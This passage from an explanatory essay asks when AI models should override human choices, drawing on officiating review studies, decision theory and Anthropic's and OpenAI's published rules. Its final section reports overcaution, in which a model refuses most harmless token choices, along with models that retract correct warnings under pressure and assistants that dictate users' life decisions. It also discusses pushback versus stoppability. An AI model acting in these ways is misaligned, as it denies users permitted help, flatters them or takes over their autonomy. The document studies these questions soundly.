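Without review, officials mistakenly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, the rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 points lower with review. In the most careful statistical test, neither change alone is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.052 and 0.256). The change just outside the line differs from the average change in the two nearest 20 mm bands inside it by 14.5 points, which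 is significant (p = 0.034). When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference fell to 10.2 points and was no longer significant, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

The two kinds of reversal have different consequences for officials. If they call a ball "in" during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the reversal settles who won the point. If they call it "out" and it was in, their call has already stopped play. The chair umpire then has to award the point or replay it, depending on whether the opponent could have returned the ball. Players can dispute that decision too. An official who wants to avoid an argument therefore has a reason to lean towards "in" on the closest balls.

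Calls within a match fit this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials shifted away from that kind of mistake. Each extra reversal of an "out" call shifted later close calls by 8.9 percentage points more than a reversal of an "in" call did. Officials also shifted more after a reversal than after a challenge that upheld their call, so review alone does not explain the change. This evidence is only suggestive, because players choose when to challenge.

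Officials did not generally seem to become careless because a machine would catch their errors. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the overall mistake rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, but the standard error was 0.8 points, so there may have been no change. For serves within 20 mm of the line, however, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 points.

To estimate the value of review, Almog and colleagues count mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line. The second row of the table shows what Hawk-Eye would have achieved if officials had kept calling as before. These are raw counts, without the adjustments in the estimates above.

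| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| With review, officials' first calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after reversals | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Many mistakes survive because players challenged only some of them. Review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls.

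If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and correcting them costs nothing, the change in officials' behaviour raises the value of review by about 32%, because review then removes 4.9 mistakes per 100 calls instead of 3.7. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court for a week, which Almog and colleagues spread over 625 close calls. On those figures, review pays for itself if a mistake does at least $1,645 of damage, compared with $2,174 if the officials' response is ignored.

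The change in behaviour lowers the value of review if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call. If it is ten times as bad, the weighted damage left after review is about 46 per 100 calls, compared with 44 if officials had not changed their behaviour.

Reversals also have costs of their own, because a replayed point is not the same as the rally that the call interrupted. The general formula is

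cost of an initial mistake = (share left uncorrected × damage) + (share corrected × cost of the remedy)

If correcting a mistake does as much harm as the mistake itself, reversing decisions has no net benefit. Review is then worthwhile only if people decide better because they expect it, which in these data would prevent about 1.4 mistakes per 100 calls. A designer who tests an assistant's override rule on past decisions is doing the calculation in the table's second row, and may overestimate or underestimate the rule's value.

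### Challenges in baseball

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter lets a pitch pass, the umpire behind home plate judges whether it went through the strike zone. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and a tracking system upholds or overturns it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied the baseball season up to 24 August. In 1,974 games, players made 8,447 challenges, and the system overturned the umpire's call in 4,525 of them, or 53.6%. That figure is a poor measure of how often umpires are wrong, because players challenge calls they doubt and have a reason to save their challenges. Players left many wrong calls unchallenged, and seemed to rely more on what they could see immediately than on the exact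 edge of the zone.

The baseball system reviews a call only when a player challenges it, and its decision is then final. Players therefore determine both which mistakes it corrects and what feedback umpires receive. At Zalando, the algorithm acted on every change in the treatment group without anyone asking. An assistant that reversed a choice only on request would be closer to the baseball system, although baseball players ask to reverse somebody else's decision and stand to gain from the reversal.

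After the automated system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the zone where they had been wrong. The adjustment was temporary and did not consistently last into the next game. Over the season, the boundary umpires applied moved closer to the automated one than the trend since 2015 would predict, but their consistency did not improve noticeably beyond its existing trend.

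The league also changed the definition of the strike zone in 2026, which makes the seasonal shift hard to interpret. The new zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or about 19 to 39 inches above the ground for someone six feet tall. Lee and colleagues measured all 12 seasons against one fixed zone to allow for this, but umpires' calls may have shifted because of the new definition, the threat of review or both. The adjustments after individual reversals are better evidence that umpires respond to correction, since the definition did not change from one pitch to the next.

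### Leaving the final choice to people

An organisation can also limit the damage from human mistakes by narrowing people's options, without letting a machine replace their decisions. In Straitouri and colleagues' wildfire game, an agent scored each available action from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Players did best when the system offered only actions scoring within about 0.1 of the top. Although this left them little freedom, they outperformed the agent alone.

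A well-chosen margin cannot do worse on average than the agent or the player alone, because the search includes both extremes, one where the agent in effect decides and one where the player does. The study used the same margin in every situation, though a system could allow more freedom where the agent is less reliable. Straitouri and colleagues point out that they tested a single toy game. Their method also requires a list of separate actions, so it could narrow a choice of treatments but not a choice of dose on a continuous scale.

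Another way is to keep the AI's answer from the person until they have decided. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie, so the first person is overruled only when the second gives the same answer as the AI.

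Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending, to reconstruct what would have happened if an independent second person had settled disagreements between the first person and the AI. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain came from disagreements. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person initially disagreed. People who received advice switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person disagreed. Advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Per 100 cases, disagreements led to about 21 correct decisions when a second person settled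 them and 17.5 when people received advice.

The method requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and works best when that person is a good decision-maker. When a member of the strongest third of decision-makers broke the ties, someone from the weakest third gained about 17 points compared with deciding with AI advice. People alone did barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, and on that task AI advice with an explanation sometimes worked better than a tie-breaker.

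### Choices that turn on taste

Zalando's managers try to raise the company's profit, line judges have to say where the ball landed, and every player of the wildfire game got the same score for saving the same trees. But someone who takes a sure $35 over a 50% chance of $80 has only their own preferences to satisfy, which payment records don't show.

The methods for learning from records are much less useful here. In the bail data, outcomes are missing only for people who had to post bail. In the choice between $35 and a gamble, we don't know how much the outcome was worth to the person, whichever option they took. Switching someone from the $35 to the gamble helps them if they misjudged the odds but harms them if they dislike disappointment. We cannot tell these two kinds of people apart from their choices alone, so more records would not narrow the range of possible effects, and the cautious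 rule of Ben-Michael and colleagues would always defer.

The alternatives to overriding also work differently when a choice depends on taste for risk. If a system like that of Straitouri and colleagues scored the two options by average payoff, the gamble would get 1 and the $35 would get 0, so a margin of 0.1 would leave only the gamble. A second person who breaks a tie about a skin lesion looks at the same lesion as the first, but one who broke a tie about the $35 would be adding their own taste for risk.

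Results about facts also apply to many choices that depend on taste, because those choices depend on facts too. A person may prefer the safe option and still be wrong about what the risky one has been paying. An assistant with good records can correct that belief and use past cases to check how often its corrections were right.

People using an assistant at home would probably also respond to reversals as the officials did, because the officials were reacting to the trouble a reversal causes, which can arise even when there is no right answer. The evidence is limited to professionals working in public with a nearly perfect machine, and Almog and colleagues expect it to apply best where the reviewing system is very accurate. If people do respond this way at home, a user who knows that the assistant tends to reverse safe choices might start picking gambles to avoid the interruption. An assistant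 that learns from choices would then wrongly infer that the user had come to like risk.

For a matter of taste, the closest thing to an observed outcome is whether people keep their choice when they reconsider it. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students to reconsider their conflicting choices, the students revised fewer than half of them. Even if an assistant treated every revision as proof of a mistake, it would be far below the 79% certainty it needs to override the choice of the $35 on the grounds of misjudged odds.

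## Who decides what counts as a mistake

A camera can show where a tennis ball landed, but nothing comparable can show that someone who took a sure $35 should have taken an even chance of $80. The case for overriding them rests on four claims:

1. The person has a preference between the options.
2. Their choice goes against it.
3. The assistant knows this.
4. An override gains the person more than it costs them.

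Economists and philosophers have challenged each of them.

### Whether there is a preference to find

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is good for people from their choices alone, without assuming hidden preferences. Under their rule, one option counts as better for a person than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented.

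The wording of a choice often affects what people choose. Suppose someone can take $35 or an even chance of winning $80. An assistant could instead tell them that $80 is already theirs, and that they must either hand back $45 or accept an even chance of losing it all. The final sums are the same, but with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the person takes the $35 under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then ranks neither option above the other.

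On its own, the rule can never support an override, because someone who takes the $35 over the gamble shows that they sometimes prefer the $35. To call the choice a mistake, the assistant must first exclude it from the evidence. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if there are separate grounds for thinking that the person misread the situation. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. These visitors misjudge whether the road is clear, so stepping out isn't evidence that they want to be hit.

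In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that behavioural welfare economics assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose consistent preferences would emerge if psychological errors were removed. They consider a cafeteria customer whose choice between cake and fruit depends on which is displayed more prominently. Even with perfect reasoning, memory and self-control, the customer may still want whichever is in front. The display can change what the customer wants without causing an error of reasoning, so removing errors need not reveal one true preference.

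We can identify many mistakes without assuming an inner agent, though. The visitor in London would say they want to cross safely, and a player who believes a machine pays 40 cents when it pays 60 would say they want the most money. Both make choices that don't serve an aim they already have. The objection is much stronger when someone knows all the facts and the only dispute is over how much weight they give to a chance of winning. Where Benjamin and colleagues' students chose to leave conflicts as they were, they may have had no settled preference for an assistant to restore.

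### Caution that breaks expected utility

Even a person with clear preferences may reasonably choose in ways that expected utility theory forbids. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Nate and Kate, who are each choosing a restaurant. Both value dinner at a fashionable new place more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre place that takes reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate tries the new place and Kate books the mediocre one. If those values are utilities, Kate's choice is a mistake under expected utility theory.

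The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2013 that such a choice can be rational. Kate may want the same things as Nate and judge the odds equally well, but care more about guaranteeing herself something decent than about making something excellent possible. For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's formula is

value = utility of the worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse one)

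Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight the person gives to improving on the worst case. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is p², anyone who values $5 million about 1.2 to 3 times as much as $1 million makes both choices Allais described.

If someone values money in proportion to its amount and r(p) is p to the power 1.25, an even chance gets a weight of 0.42. The gamble is then worth $33.64 to them, so they take the $35. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters give an even chance the same weight. Prospect theory treats this weight as a distortion of the odds, but for Buchak, someone who sees the odds correctly can weigh them this way.

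Defenders of expected utility reply that people who follow it do better in the long run. Someone who takes the $35 a hundred times ends up with $3,500, while a hundred gambles pay $4,000 on average, with only about a 10% chance of paying less than $3,500. But under Buchak's formula, a person who considers all hundred together also prefers the gambles, because the set is worth more than $3,700. So someone who refuses each gamble separately may be failing to consider them together. An assistant can point that out, but the long-run argument doesn't justify overriding a person who faces the gamble once.

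Buchak's argument alone is not enough to rule out overriding the choice of $35. If the weight of 0.42 reflects the person's attitude, an override costs them $1.36. If it is a misjudgement and they really value money in proportion to its amount, an override gains them $5. Under the threshold rule, the assistant would need to be only about 21% sure of the misjudgement to override. With prospect theory's curved values, the same weight gave a threshold of 79%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on an assumption about utility that the assistant can hardly check.

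### Informed and uninformed choices

A person's choices alone cannot show whether they reflect a bias or a preference, so an assistant needs other evidence to identify a mistake. The clearest evidence is that the person lacks a relevant fact. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) considers someone about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, with no time to warn them. Mill thinks a bystander may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. But if falling is only a risk, and the person understands it, Mill thinks others should warn them and let them decide whether to take it.

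Suppose a person chooses a gamble, and the assistant knows that its operator failed to pay out last week. Delaying the order for a few seconds to tell them is like stopping someone from stepping onto a bridge they don't know is unsafe. If they still want the gamble, their choice is informed, and the assistant no longer has this reason to stop it.

A person who hears "50%" and treats it as 42% falls between the two cases. Someone in favour of overriding could say that this person can recite the number without understanding it. But about 80% of the people in Bruhin and colleagues' data distorted probabilities, so this argument would let an assistant override most people's choices about risk. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues found that understanding the odds does not reliably remove caution either.

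### The value of deciding for oneself

Overriding an informed choice for the person's own good is paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it as interfering with someone's autonomy without their consent because you believe it will benefit them, and Clatterbuck and colleagues adopt his definition. If autonomy matters for its own sake, there is always some reason not to do this, though stronger reasons can outweigh it in extreme cases.

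The threshold rule has room for this reason in c, the cost of intervening. In the example based on Buchak's formula, the threshold is

q > (1.36 + c) / 6.36

If having their own decision stand is worth $2 to the person, the confidence the assistant needs to override them rises from 21% to 53%. At $4 it is 84%, and at $5 or more no level of confidence is enough. A person may care very little about having the final say over a spam filter but a great deal about having it over their savings.

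Some of the harm from an override may appear only later. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a randomized trial in which people who used an AI agent meant to help them reflect did worse on measures of settling on a choice and coming to feel that it was truly theirs. The paper also cites self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, which predicts that people hold less firmly to choices they make under outside pressure. The agent only talked with people, so the trial does not measure the effect of an override, though an override puts more pressure on a person than a conversation does.

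People also willingly hand over decisions, and someone who has agreed to this loses little when an assistant decides. The objection is therefore weakest when the person gave permission beforehand, but then the assistant is not strictly overriding them.

### One user or a thousand

The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that a risk can look different to a user and to the designer of the assistant that takes it. Suppose 1,000 users each choose between $35 and an even chance of $80. If the assistant always takes the $35, they receive $35,000 in total. If it always gambles, they receive $40,000 on average, and the chance of a total below $35,000 is only about 1 in 25,000. A designer who looks at the total would see every cautious choice as a mistake, although each may be reasonable for the person who makes it.

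The answer depends on whom the assistant acts for. Users don't share their winnings, so about 500 of them would get nothing, and the large total would not help someone who wanted a sure $35. The designer's view becomes relevant if a company pools the results or the same person faces the choice many times.

### Whose attitude to risk an assistant should use

An assistant that chooses for someone needs an attitude to risk, even if it never overrides anyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues take three options for that attitude from Thoma's work. The last column shows what each option means for the $35 if the user is cautious.

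| View | Attitude the assistant uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential | The user's own, as closely as possible | Takes the $35 |
| Required | One set by an outside standard | Takes the gamble if the standard is the highest average payoff |
| Permissive | Any reasonable one, including its designer's | May do either |

Buchak argued in 2017 that someone who decides for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown, or for several people at once, should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. An assistant that followed this rule would take the $35 for a new user rather than gamble. But once the user has chosen a gamble, their attitude is no longer unknown, so the rule gives no reason to reverse the choice.

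The permissive view fits the way many professionals work. Doctors don't have to order every test that an anxious patient wants. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. Clatterbuck and colleagues also apply this view to unreasonable users, such as a driver who wants an autonomous car to go 30 miles an hour over the limit. In these examples, professionals have a reason to decline based on their own judgement, which is a weaker power than replacing the client's decision.

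Whether an assistant should override a user's attitude to risk depends partly on whether the user minds the risk itself. Pat and Matt equally dislike waiting at airports and equally dislike missing flights, but Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. If Pat would spend the shorter wait worrying, or sees caution as part of who she is, a later taxi would leave her worse off even if she caught the plane. If neither of them minds the risk itself, an assistant could use a better strategy for both. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that a proxy agent, such as one that writes its user's emails, should defer to the user, but they leave open whether a tool should.

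### The rules that AI companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed rules for how their assistants should handle such disagreements. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does the same for OpenAI's models, and the version described here is dated 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised it in December 2025 and August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises and stating an assistant's limits, along with minor edits, but no change to the principles below.

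| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's choice looks unwise | Voice concern, then respect the choice | Push back politely, then respect the choice | Override if a mistake is probable enough |
| The request may be a slip | Ask if it is genuinely ambiguous | Ask before any costly step | Ask in the middle range of probabilities |
| A better action lies outside the request | Point it out, and hold unrequested acts to a higher standard | Ask for permission, and never exceed the agreed scope | Act if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss |
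| The assistant will not do the task | Decline openly | Decline only if a higher-ranking rule requires it | No rule |

Anthropic says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can explain its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user's way. The same applies when someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, because that decision is theirs to make. Claude may decline a task without giving its reasons, but it should not quietly do a worse job instead. Anthropic considers Claude more responsible for acts that nobody requested, just as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions.

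OpenAI is stricter about acting without permission. An assistant and its user should share an understanding of which steps it may take, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. The assistant may not go beyond those limits even if that seems to be in the user's interest. If a user has trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. If it has permission to clean up a mailbox, it should offer to archive old emails instead of deleting them, so that the user can reverse a mistake.

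The companies and the theory largely agree about when AI assistants should ask people questions. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, which is the calculation Horvitz built into LookOut. OpenAI also warns that people who are constantly asked for confirmation start to approve everything automatically. Tong's warehouse model likewise led to the advice to ask rarely.

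The threshold rule and the companies' rules differ when the assistant is confident. The threshold rule allows an override if the probability of a mistake is high enough, while the companies' rules never allow one if the choice affects only the user. In the $35 example, the user loses little without an override, because the assistant can ask them a question and its estimate is unreliable. Different models also have different attitudes to risk, and an error in one model would affect all of its users at once. Users lose more in bandit tasks, where an assistant that pulled a different arm sometimes helped people a good deal. They can avoid most of this loss by agreeing at the start that the assistant may sometimes choose for them.

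Anthropic also forbids Claude to use persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude may influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. An assistant that knows the median person's parameters could get them to take the gamble by telling them that the $80 is already theirs. This would not count as an override, because they would agree to the switch, but the rule would still forbid it.

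*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) describes a tension in any such rules: a model should push back on an instruction that leads to a bad result, but a model that resists instructions is harder to stop. Anthropic's answer is that if the company itself asks Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply and express any disagreement in words. The company reasons that stopping is rarely harmful and that being able to stop a model is an important safeguard. The robot in the off-switch game has a different reason to accept being switched off: it is unsure what the person wants, and the person's decision is evidence of it.

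### Refusals that a user can overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues go further than the companies in working out what should happen after a refusal. They want a machine to give reasons whenever it refuses, and in many cases to let the user insist. The user would have to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. Whether they may insist depends on the reason for the refusal:

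| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers others or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has more pressing work | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a robot that refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. If the reason is the owner's health, they would let the owner overrule it. Anthropic's rule on risky personal choices is similar, but its position on unethical tasks differs from theirs. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they would let a user who understands the violation and accepts liability force the machine to go ahead. Both companies keep some prohibitions that no user can lift.

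Their treatment of danger to the user is not entirely consistent. The table lets a user accept the danger, as a surgeon might insist on a risky operation. But they hold that a blind person should not be able to force a robot guide dog to lead them in front of a car. Mill's distinction would explain the difference, since the surgeon knows the danger and the blind person cannot see the car. The table would cover both cases if it sorted refusals by what the user knows as well as by who is in danger.

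### How models behave when users insist

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its rules, and recent tests of models from many developers show several kinds of failure.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) put sixty models through conversations in which a user pushes harder over four messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies. In one scene, the user wants the model to approve a bad plan. Most current models warned the user twice and then apologised for warning them. The study counts this as giving in, though it accepts that many readers will find it reasonable. The companies' rules suggest that a model should respect the user's decision to go ahead but has no reason to take back a correct warning. The researchers kept only scenes on which a trial group of models had disagreed, so the results do not show how often models give in during ordinary use.

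Some assistants replace the user's judgement with their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a pattern in which an assistant told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers, without asking what they valued. These exchanges sometimes ran to 200 messages or more. Users sought the assistant's permission and often adopted its standards as their own, although it had no power to override them. An assistant that can only correct people can therefore still end up deciding for them, especially if they ask it to.

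Models can also refuse too often. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to make most of the token choices that Mikaelson and colleagues asked it to make for a person. Anthropic warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and choosing between small numbers of tokens with no stated use seems harmless. A user who wanted to delegate such a choice would have to make it themselves.

Users' reactions are a poor guide to when an assistant should refuse a request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people talked to chatbots that complied or refused in different ways. The chatbot's response style explained about 22% of the variation in people's views of what it ought to do, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. A designer who adjusted an assistant until users stopped complaining would probably learn how to phrase refusals without learning when they are right.
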